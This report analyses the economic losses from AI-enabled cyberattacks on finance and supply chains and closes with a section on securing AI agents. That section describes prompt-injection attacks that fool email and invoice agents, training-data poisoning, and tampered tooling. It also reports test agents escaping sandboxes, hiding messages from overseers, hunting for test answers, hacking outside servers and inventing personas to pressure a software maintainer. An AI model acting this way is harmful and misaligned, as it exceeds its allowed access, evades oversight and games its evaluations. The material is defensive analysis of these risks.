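GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion of damage look considerably easier, but they would still be unprecedented. If damage is proportional to the number of people affected and the length of the blackout, $10 billion means ten million people without power for a week, or about 1,000 times the worst recorded case. Finance ministries should include such an event in their stress tests, but they have no past cases from which to calculate its probability.

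### A worked national estimate

The GovAI baseline is a little over 0.4 percent of world output. At that share, a hypothetical country with a GDP of $3 trillion would lose about $13 billion a year. This is only a starting point, because losses are not exactly proportional to GDP. If AI raised these losses by 20 percent, it would add $2.6 billion a year, or 0.09 percent of GDP.

The estimate also includes a rare event that would cost $30 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. If AI raised the probability of such an event from 2 percent a year to 6 percent, the chance of at least one in a decade would rise from about 18 percent to 46 percent. The tripling resembles the ratio in the worm survey, but the 2 percent is purely an assumption.

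| | Without added AI effect | With it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | $13.0 billion | $15.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Rare event, as a yearly average | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total expected loss | $13.6 billion | $17.4 billion | $3.8 billion |

The added loss totals about 0.13 percent of GDP. The $30 billion figure for the rare event is questionable because it is more than ten times the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. Even a worldwide worm that caused $150 billion in losses, Halstead and Righetti's upper limit, would cost this country only about $4 billion if each country's share were proportional to its GDP. To lose $30 billion, the country would have to be the main target or lose an essential service such as payments.

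An analyst can see which assumption matters most by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed. The baseline range below comes from scaling the GovAI interval to this country. The uplift range reflects the rise of a few tens of percent, or possibly zero, that incident response firms saw in October 2026. The other two ranges are illustrative.

| Assumption changed | Range tried | Added loss per year |
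|---|---|---|
| Uplift in ordinary losses | 0 to 50% | $1.2 billion to $7.7 billion |
| Baseline loss | $2.6 billion to $26 billion | $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion |
| Damage from the rare event | $10 billion to $100 billion | $3.0 billion to $6.6 billion |
| Yearly probability of the rare event with AI | 2% to 10% | $2.6 billion to $5.0 billion |

The expected loss is most sensitive to the uplift, followed by the baseline. The formula multiplies the two, so doubling either has the same effect. The uplift matters more only because its range is wider relative to its starting value of 20 percent. If both are at the top of their ranges, the added loss is $14.2 billion. Better evidence on how much AI increases ordinary fraud and ransomware would therefore improve this estimate more than another study of a rare disaster.

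A ministry deciding how large a reserve to hold would reach a different conclusion. Suppose it wants to cover losses in 19 years out of 20. If the rare event has a 2 percent probability, it is too unlikely to affect the reserve, and the ministry plans for $13 billion. At 6 percent, the ministry has to plan for $45.6 billion, although the expected loss is only $3.8 billion higher. The size of the reserve therefore depends mostly on whether the event's probability exceeds 5 percent and how much damage it would do.

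### Defence and double counting

The 20 percent in the example should be a net figure, after allowing for better defence. If AI leads to 50 percent more attempts but defenders using AI cut the chance of success by a fifth, losses rise by 20 percent. If defenders cut it by a third, losses don't rise. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that AI could even reduce cybercrime overall. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their model because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster, so their results show what might happen without those defences.

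The net effect also changes over time. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help people find flaws and write exploits and patches faster, but to speed up patch installation less. The risk of worms would therefore rise in the first weeks or months after a more capable model's release. Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. A five-year budget should use a separate uplift for each year, because each more capable model can raise the risk again.

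About a fifth of the GovAI total is spending on prevention, which does not automatically rise when criminals steal more. Excluding it lowers the example's baseline to $10.4 billion, and a 20 percent uplift then adds $2.1 billion. If the country buys more protection in response, that extra spending is a further cost of AI, even if it stops every additional attack.

Adding up separate scenarios can count the same damage twice. One of the nine models from Murray and colleagues covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and it includes the cost of ransomware attacks that use those passwords. Adding a general estimate for ransomware would count some of these attacks again. Rare events can also be counted twice if the baseline comes from a year with a very large attack.

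The baseline may also already include some of AI's effect. Losses recorded in 2025 include some from AI-written scams, so an uplift applied to them should cover only what AI has added since then. The $30 billion in the example is the loss to the whole economy. An analyst who separately models how losses spread between firms should start from the first victim's own loss, to avoid counting the damage to its suppliers and customers twice.

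## Tracing how one attack spreads through an economy

The $30 billion figure in the worked estimate above was an assumption. To find a better one, an analyst has to work out which services would stop if a particular supplier failed, how long they could keep running before they stopped, and what their customers would do during the outage.

### Mapping common dependencies

A dependency map begins with a list of the services a country can't do without for long. The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, is a reasonable place to start. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a digital outage could shut down services including communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting.

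The operators of each service then say which suppliers they rely on, how long they can keep going without each one, and how much of the work a substitute could take over. In an invented region, the answers might look like this:

| Service | Value per day | Relies on | Can run without it for | Share a substitute could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sales in shops | $300 million | Cloud A | no time at all | 50%, in cash |
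| Food wholesale | $100 million | Cloud A | 2 days | 40%, with paper lists |
| Hospital pharmacies | $20 million | Cloud A | 4 days | 75%, by telephone |
| Fuel deliveries | $80 million | Software firm B | 3 days | 25%, by telephone |

A rough loss for each service is

V × (1 − s) × (T − b)

where V is the value per day, s is the share that the substitute carries, T is the length of the outage in days and b is the number of days the service can run without the supplier. If the outage is shorter than b, the loss is zero.

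A five-day failure of Cloud A would cost $935 million: $750 million in card sales, $180 million in food wholesale and $5 million in pharmacies. This total is somewhat too high, because shops could not have sold all of the food that failed to arrive. A one-day failure of Cloud A would cost only $150 million, because the wholesalers and pharmacies would still have stock. A five-day failure at software firm B would cost $120 million.

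The analyst has to check the substitutes as carefully as the suppliers. If the region's cash machines also run on Cloud A, people can spend only the cash they already hold. If that cash covers 10 percent of card sales instead of 50, the five-day loss in card sales rises from $750 million to $1.35 billion. Money is the wrong measure for the pharmacies, because a $5 million loss could mean patients going without insulin.

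Finance has better records of its technology dependencies than most sectors. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that an EU oversight scheme has covered 19 critical suppliers since January 2026. But the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns that the registers may omit subcontractors and open-source components, and some institutions don't have to keep a register.

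### Halted production

The NotPetya attack of 2017 shows how much an obscure supplier can matter. Russian military intelligence planted the worm in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It then spread from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of several multinationals to the rest of those companies. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers wanted to paralyse Ukraine, so they did not design it to keep track of the codes for unlocking files. Microsoft had already released a patch for the main flaw, but the worm could collect passwords on one unpatched machine and use them to enter patched ones.

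The best evidence on how the damage spread comes from Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*. They identified eight listed companies that the worm had disabled, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. Together, the eight reported costs of about $1.8 billion. The economists then used a database of almost a million supply relationships to find the companies' customers and examined how those customers' profits changed.

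The customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, four times as much as the eight victims, so the combined loss was about five times the victims' own. The ratio was similar in the Jaguar Land Rover case, where the estimated loss to the economy was about seven times what the company recorded.

The losses fell mainly on customers that had few alternative suppliers or bought specialised inputs. These customers kept up investment and employment by using cash reserves and drawing on existing credit lines, though banks charged them more for the credit. Afterwards they were more likely to find new suppliers in the same industry and drop the attacked ones, so some attacked suppliers lost business permanently.

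Crosignani and colleagues found no significant harm to the victims' own suppliers, or to the customers' customers. An analyst modelling a similar outage could reasonably stop at the victim's direct customers. But Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers lost heavily, probably because production there stopped for five weeks and a maker of parts for one car company can't easily sell them to another.

The $7.3 billion estimate is uncertain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reports that the study's first draft put the figure at $15 billion. The revision a year later roughly halved that figure and called the new estimate conservative. The database covers mostly large listed firms, so it misses many small customers with little cash to fall back on. But lost profits overstate the loss to the economy when a competitor makes the sale instead.

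The eight companies do not account for all the direct damage either. The Irregular Warfare Initiative counted $4.9 billion in publicly reported losses, nearly half of the $10 billion usually quoted for the whole attack. It put FedEx's loss at $1 billion, while Crosignani and colleagues used $400 million. If the $10 billion covers only the victims' own costs, adding the customers' losses brings the total to about $17 billion.

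### One supplier, many customers

An outage at a shared supplier reaches all its customers at once, without having to spread from company to company along a supply chain. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused such an outage without any attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents lost systems the same morning.

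The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, more than $5 billion. That averages at least $10 million each, though the losses were surely very uneven. Losses at smaller firms, in public services and in the rest of the world would add to the total. Less than 1 percent of Windows computers crashed, which suggests that the damage depends more on which machines rely on a supplier than on what share of them do.

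The outage was also mild compared with what an attacker could do through the same channel. The faulty update left the computers' data intact, and engineers knew the cause within hours, but an attacker could have erased the data and hidden the cause. The British government learned from the outage, adding a "digital resilience failure" to the National Risk Register in July 2026 (Defence Online, 2026).

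Moving away from large suppliers would not clearly make banks safer. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports the ECB's argument that these suppliers may have privileged access to frontier models and the expertise to use them to protect clients. A bank that runs its own servers may have more failures than a big cloud company, but those failures don't disable other banks' systems. Outsourcing therefore tends to reduce frequent small losses while making a rare large one possible.

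### Payments, records and deposits

A payment system outage can affect firms whose own systems are working. FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a failure at Google Cloud in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the finance company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions. If such an outage lasted a week, shops would lose sales on the first day. Customers would then empty the cash machines, and by the end of the week some employers would be unable to pay wages.

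Payments between banks can also jam. Suppose bank A is waiting for $100 million from bank B before it pays bank C, and C needs A's payment to pay B. If B's systems fail, all three payments stop, even though A's and C's systems still work. Central banks can supply the missing money if they can tell who owes what to whom.

Corrupted records are harder to recover from than a simple outage. When a system is down, everyone knows it, and the last balances are still correct. If an intruder has been altering balances for three weeks, the bank has probably copied the errors into its backups. It has to find the last clean copy and then replay every genuine transaction since. Until it finishes, it can't safely let customers withdraw money.

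Eventually, frightened depositors may withdraw their money. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and $2 billion in cash or assets it can sell the same day. If customers withdraw $400 million a day, the $2 billion lasts five days. The bank then has to borrow money or sell its other assets quickly at low prices. Such sales reduce the value of similar assets at other banks, which may make their depositors nervous too.

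A bank can suffer a run even if its own systems were never breached. The European Systemic Risk Board has warned of runs on companies or even countries that people think are less secure, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

### ESRB's three scenarios

In June 2026 the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). Its report the following month includes three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity. The ESRB does not present them as forecasts or assign them probabilities. They are useful mainly because an analyst can check the assumptions behind each one.

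In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to attack small and medium-sized banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Some cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt. Most of the banks lose little, and only one goes through resolution, the official procedure for winding up or rescuing a failing bank. But customers still move their deposits to larger banks, and rating agencies downgrade the smaller ones, which raises their borrowing costs. The scenario depends on depositors punishing small banks in general for losses that most of them have easily absorbed. Deposit insurance would make that less likely, at least for ordinary households.

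In the second scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy on large EU banks, central banks and supervisors. Within three months, the intruders are well established in most of these institutions. Payments continue as normal, but over several years foreign competitors use the stolen plans to win contracts and market share. The scenario depends on the intruders staying hidden for a long time and on defenders dismissing the anomalies they see as noise. In the tests by the security firm Irregular, the newest model had improved least at evading detection.

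This scenario also assumes that only a few actors will have access to the best models. That assumption has weakened since the ESRB wrote the scenario. An ECB study found that Chinese models matched Anthropic's Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after Mythos was released, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests. Wider access makes the first scenario more likely and gives spies less of an advantage.

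In the most severe scenario, a state attacks the payment, clearing and settlement systems that all banks share. (Clearing works out who owes what, and settlement moves the money or securities.) The state has also prepared a disinformation campaign to frighten the public at the same time. It fears that its AI model will leak, so it attacks earlier than planned and then deliberately leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. The result is severe short-term and long-term damage across the EU financial sector.

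This can happen only if the backup arrangements of several core systems fail together. ESRB assumes that they would at current levels of resilience, but does not demonstrate it. The scenario also assumes that intelligence services misjudge the state's intentions, that EU institutions have no comparable models, and that a government is willing to attack another economy's core directly. The risk of retaliation, which makes a deliberate blackout unlikely outside a war, also applies here. A central bank could test whether the backup arrangements fail together by shutting down two core systems in an exercise and timing how long their backups last.

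### What the official warnings rest on

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned of extreme losses from cyberattacks on finance before frontier models could carry out such attacks, as the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) shows. In May 2026, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) pointed to Claude Mythos Preview and warned that AI could make several financial firms fail at once through the software, cloud services and payment networks they share. This could lead to funding shortages, forced asset sales and doubts about solvency.

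The IMF also said the danger was reduced at the time because few people had access to the most capable models and because the specialised, closed software used in finance is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly, and the ECB's comparison with Chinese models suggests that the first has eroded. The IMF gave neither a probability nor a loss figure. In June, IMF staff published *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), in which they are less worried about new types of attack than about familiar ones spreading through shared technology.

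The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis, went further in August. Its chair, Bailey (2026), warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

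The letter followed tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI in which models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems. The tests are evidence of what models can do, while the letter's warning about concentrated suppliers concerns how the damage might spread. Neither the official summary of the letter nor the FSB (2026) press release estimates the likelihood or cost of such a crisis. The Record noted at the time that companies were issuing more patches but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Two months later, PHP2Shell brought millions of exploitation attempts but few confirmed breaches.

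The ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn et al., November 2026) draws on more data: incident reports from banks, a database of cyberattacks and AI test results. Around a fifth of the cyber incidents at euro area banks began at outside suppliers. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major incidents between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and most of those incidents had little impact. No cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area banking system.

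These data have gaps that matter for a loss estimate. EconoTimes reports that the attack database covers publicly reported attacks that were political or involved critical infrastructure, but leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. Its compilers also widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise. The probability that many banks will fail together still has to be estimated from the dependency map and exercises.

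### Putting a price on a system-wide failure

The insurance market Lloyd's of London, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated in 2023 that an attack on a major financial payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This widely quoted figure is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

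The $3.5 trillion is the difference between what the world would have produced without the attack and what it produces after the attack, so it includes losses at firms that the attackers never touched. The figure assumes that the attack happens, so it is not an expected yearly loss.

World output was roughly $105 trillion in 2023, so the Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion equals about 12 days of global production. A 10 percent fall in world output lasting four months would cost the same. Spread over five years, the loss is about 0.7 percent of output a year. An attack on one payments system could do that much damage only if it disrupted trade in many countries and recovery was slow. NotPetya's known losses were well under 1 percent of the Lloyd's figure, which is best treated as an estimate for a disaster with no precedent.

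A finance ministry can build a more transparent figure from its own assumptions, and the UK's risk register supplies some of them. In an older edition, the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack* describes a reasonable worst case in which attackers stop one core financial system for at least a week and overwrite data on its hard drives. A partial outage continues for a few weeks after that.

The hypothetical country has a GDP of $3 trillion and produces about $58 billion a week. If the attack prevents 20 percent of economic activity for one week and 5 percent for the next three, the country loses about $20 billion of output. If firms later make up half of that, the loss falls to about $10 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

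The loss depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. If it prevents 10 percent of activity for three months, the loss is $75 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP, before any lost activity is made up. The latest British register gives a reason to take a long outage seriously. In its worst case, as The Record describes it, restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances could withdraw money on a large scale. The $30 billion event falls between the two results, so that figure is plausible for a bad outage at a core payment system but far too high for an ordinary attack on one bank.

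### Could buffers, backups and central banks contain the damage?

Experience so far supports the view that they could. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. About a third crossed borders, but the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited (Cyprus Mail, *EU authorities warn of rising cross-border ICT risks in finance*, 2026). Only 10 percent involved cybersecurity (Solutions Magazine, *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*). Banks therefore get regular practice at recovering from failures, whatever the cause.

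Most financial firms could also afford the losses from a single attack. The UK government's *The Value of Resilience* (2026) includes KPMG's modelling of ransomware losses at financial firms with yearly revenue of £10 billion to £100 billion. Such a firm loses nothing in at least half of the modelled years, and its average loss is £22.3 million a year. Losses exceed £466 million in only one year in a hundred, and that amount is under 5 percent of revenue even for the smallest firm in the group. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes euro area banks as profitable, with ample cash and more capital than they need.

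Good preparation also limited the damage from NotPetya. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and its volume fell by only 20 percent because staff did much of the work by hand. The advertising company WPP lost about $15 million, far less than most other victims, because it had never fully connected its systems. Columbia SIPA (2022) draws the same lessons from the Maersk case, recommending that companies divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and that they have a reliable plan for recovering data.

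If depositors panic, a central bank can lend to any sound bank that offers good collateral. With such a loan, the bank in the earlier example would get through its sixth day of withdrawals without selling assets at a loss. Depositors also have less reason to run if they know these loans are available.

These protections work best when banks can operate normally. Customers of the firms hit by NotPetya got through the disruption by drawing on credit lines, which they couldn't have done if the attack had disabled their banks. A central bank can create unlimited money, but it can't send it through a payment system that is down or assess a borrower whose records are wrong. Capital doesn't help a bank that has the money but can't work out which customers own it.

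Preparation is also uneven. In its latest yearly review, the ECB found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92 percent of the banks it examined, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. A bank with such weaknesses might still recover from an attack, but the findings are a reason not to take recovery plans on trust.

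Buffers and central bank lending would therefore probably contain an attack that stopped one large bank, or one supplier, for several days. They offer much less protection against corrupted records or a long failure of the payment system itself. To withstand those, a country needs clean copies of the records, stored where intruders can't reach them, staff who have practised rebuilding systems from those copies, and a way for people to pay for food and fuel in the meantime. The ECB's advice that the public should hold enough cash is a cheap way to help meet the last need, since cash works even when every bank's systems are down.

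## Securing the AI systems that firms and governments use

Backups and cash limit the damage after a failure, but firms can also prevent some failures by securing the AI systems they install. Many firms rely on the same few models and tools, so an attacker who compromises one may reach all its users at once.

### How AI differs from ordinary software as a target

An AI agent receives its owner's instructions and the documents it processes as one stretch of text, so it may follow instructions that someone else has written in a document. If someone types "pay this twice" in the box for the supplier's name on an invoice, an agent may pay it twice, whereas an ordinary accounting program would look for a supplier with that name, find none and stop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, concludes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions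 from untrusted text, and that better-worded instructions from the owner will not fix this.

Testers can check the accounting program against a written specification, but nobody can write a complete one for an agent that handles ordinary email, because the right action often depends on facts outside the message. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent will pay fraudsters if it accepts every such claim and turn down honest employees if it ignores them all.

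An agent also holds permissions, so whoever misleads it can use its access to the company's mail, files and bank.

### Prompt injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested prompt injection on an AI email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. When the emails had not been adapted to the assistant, it wrongly replied in 0.67 percent of cases. They then had a second AI model rewrite the emails after each failure, often by inventing evidence that the user had already agreed. With the rewritten emails, the assistant replied in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios. The best emails also worked on other models, succeeding in 63.3 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore perfect one message and send it to thousands of firms.

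These rates measure what a determined attacker can do, not how often fraud will succeed. The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and up to 45 attempts per scenario, although its first email worked in 61.4 percent of cases. An agent may also be more likely to send a polite reply than to order a payment.

Filters that scan incoming text for suspicious wording did little against this kind of deception. Two such filters, both made by Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing neutral emails from ones that falsely claimed authority, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

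Criminals are already trying prompt injection. It was among the main kinds of attack that the security company Wiz recorded when it ran decoy AI servers for 90 days, according to *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. The economic harm would probably resemble that of invoice fraud, with many small thefts that cost little to repeat, plus leaks of confidential data by AI agents.

### Poisoned training data

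A model learns from examples, so someone who can add or alter examples can change what it does. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments, and a criminal adds several hundred fraudulent payments that share an odd reference and are labelled "honest". The detector may then pass every payment with that reference and still do well in the bank's tests. The bank would lose money until someone noticed the pattern, and would then have to find the bad examples and retrain the model. If a supplier had sold the detector to 50 banks, all of them would be exposed.

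Most of the recent evidence concerns opportunities for attack. Wiz's *AI Cyberattacks* reports that 65 percent of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI firms, had leaked secrets such as access keys. Some of these secrets could let an outsider tamper with model training, though a leaked key does not prove that anyone used it.

In July 2026 OpenAI test agents gained administrator-level access to servers at Hugging Face, where developers around the world download models and training data. The agents were looking for something else. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A criminal with the same access could have tried to poison data that thousands of firms use.

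### Tampered components and tools

Developers build AI systems largely from other people's software, and attackers can tamper with that software before developers install it. LiteLLM, for example, is a free program that passes requests to models from different companies, so it often holds the access keys for all of them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that one criminal group compromised LiteLLM and another used the compromise to break into Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. The thieves reportedly took about four terabytes of data.

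In October, attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that its owner had never cancelled. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that they then published a malicious package that stole more passwords and installed a backdoor.

Attackers can use what they steal in one attack to carry out the next. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* found supply-chain attacks on an unprecedented scale in the first half of 2026, and other groups were still using the stolen passwords months later. The economic danger is the same as in the NotPetya attack, when a single tampered program, M.E.Doc, reached every company that had installed it.

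### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it privately and remove its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The developer loses part of the value of its investment, but the wider economy could lose more. Attackers would get the best model at once instead of waiting four to seven months for an open-weight equivalent, and defenders would lose that time to make repairs.

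In 2026, a small group in a private online chat began using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials. The group guessed the model's online location using data stolen from Mercor. It reportedly used the model only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*.

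The group had gained access to the model, which Anthropic could cut off, but had not obtained its weights. The case still weakens the argument that a short list of approved users keeps a dangerous model safe, because the list included contractors and the model's safety depended partly on their security. Surnow's *Who Pays?* also cites a leak of Claude source code as a reason to doubt that Anthropic can contain its models, but source code is the software around a model and does not include its weights.

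Attackers can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing the model itself. In distillation, they collect many of its answers and train their own model on them. OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, described an attack on its users' accounts in October as large-scale distillation, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

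### Misuse of an agent's access

An attacker can exploit an AI system by stealing its keys, without misleading or altering the model. The keys may open a firm's files and databases, as happened at Binance, where thieves used an internal AI tool to take over engineers' computers. They also let criminals run expensive models at the victim's expense, which security firms call LLMjacking. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million at some organisations.

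Companies that store API keys for many customers are the most rewarding targets, and attackers hit several in October 2026. The OpenCode breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4 percent of its account console's users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). Some users found charges of more than $1,000. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) reports hacks at three more developer platforms.

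The attack on Railway, a cloud platform, is the best documented. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the company's account, hackers found an unknown flaw on 20 October, copied internal source code and studied it to find a second way in. For about 26 hours, they used AI agents to search for openings while Railway's engineers tried to close them. The hackers could have read the secrets of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, though this figure is not a count of actual thefts. They also ran up about $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges.

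Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in the same month. Notion, a workplace software company, was among the affected customers and had to warn some of its own customers. The charges disclosed so far are tiny compared with a baseline loss of $500 billion a year. The stolen secrets matter more because they can give access to systems unrelated to AI.

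### When test agents attacked real organisations

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI that preceded the Financial Stability Board's warning were accidents. Staff had given AI agents hacking exercises with some safeguards turned off, and the agents targeted outside organisations without being told to. Analysts should include these cases when estimating AI's cost to the economy, but not when estimating how much AI helps criminals.

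The most serious incident began with OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and exploited flaws in it to get online. They then looked for the answers to their test, ExploitGym. On 10 July an agent found exposed passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the internet, and within two days agents had used two zero-day flaws to take over several groups of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

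OpenAI staff had seen some of the messages in late May but had not understood them. The alert that led the company to discover the intrusion came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth in records this search had missed. According to the instructions in each case, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one test Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed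 anything.

Anthropic initially called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It now attributes them partly to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that its targets were real, it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

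AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a free software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

India's cybersecurity agency said that test agents had reached business records and personal data at several organisations, which learned of it only when the developers reported it. The Tribune's *Cybersecurity a challenge in the AI age* notes that the agency did not name the victims or the developers. Some of these cases may therefore be ones that OpenAI or Anthropic also disclosed, so a combined total could count them twice.

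### Protecting an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a catering firm has an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices and can order payments. It handles 200 invoices a month, averaging £1,000, from an account that holds £400,000. A criminal sends an invoice in the name of the firm's fish supplier, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the new account. If the agent can pay any amount to anyone, the firm could lose all £400,000.

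Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its job requires. The firm lets the agent pay only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit, up to £5,000 per payment and £20,000 a day. The forged invoice now fails because the new account is not on the list. If someone tricks a member of staff into adding the account, the daily limit still caps the loss. Neither rule stops a genuine supplier from sending an inflated bill.

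The firm can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes payments. A model with no permissions reads each invoice and fills in a form with the supplier's number, the order number and the amount. An ordinary program then checks the form against the order and the delivery record, and the paying agent never receives the invoice. Hidden instructions can still make the reading model enter a false amount, but the false amount will pass the check only if it is close to the amount for what the firm ordered. The drawback is that the system also discards legitimate notes, such as an offer of £50 off for spoiled fish.

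Human approval works best when people have few decisions to make. A clerk who spent five minutes on every invoice would need nearly 17 hours a month and would probably soon start approving them without reading them. Checking only payments above £5,000 and changes of bank account, perhaps a dozen cases, would take an hour and leave time to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. This check misses frauds below the limit.

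Combining safeguards makes a system much safer only if they fail for different reasons. If the separated system passes one forged invoice in ten and the clerk misses one in five, one in 50 gets through. But if the clerk sees only a summary that the AI wrote, a forgery that misleads the AI will usually mislead the clerk too, and the share that gets through rises towards one in ten.

A log of what the agent read and did helps the firm recover money and find the weak point, but only after the payment has gone. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) that AI needs real-time oversight because later detection is not enough. The monitoring program should judge the agent by its actions. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents, the ones that could block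 actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

Outside testers can find errors that the firm has overlooked, such as a list of bank accounts that the firm wrongly thought the agent could not edit. Even AI developers need outside testers. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that researchers got into one of OpenAI's code repositories in September. But a test covers only what the testers think to try. The firm should also repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

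The same agent faces other kinds of compromise, which call for somewhat different safeguards.

| What goes wrong | Most useful safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data taught the model to misread certain invoices | comparing each invoice with the order | overcharges too small for the comparison to catch |
| A tampered add-on copies invoices to an outsider | a short list of addresses the system may contact | data sent through a permitted service |
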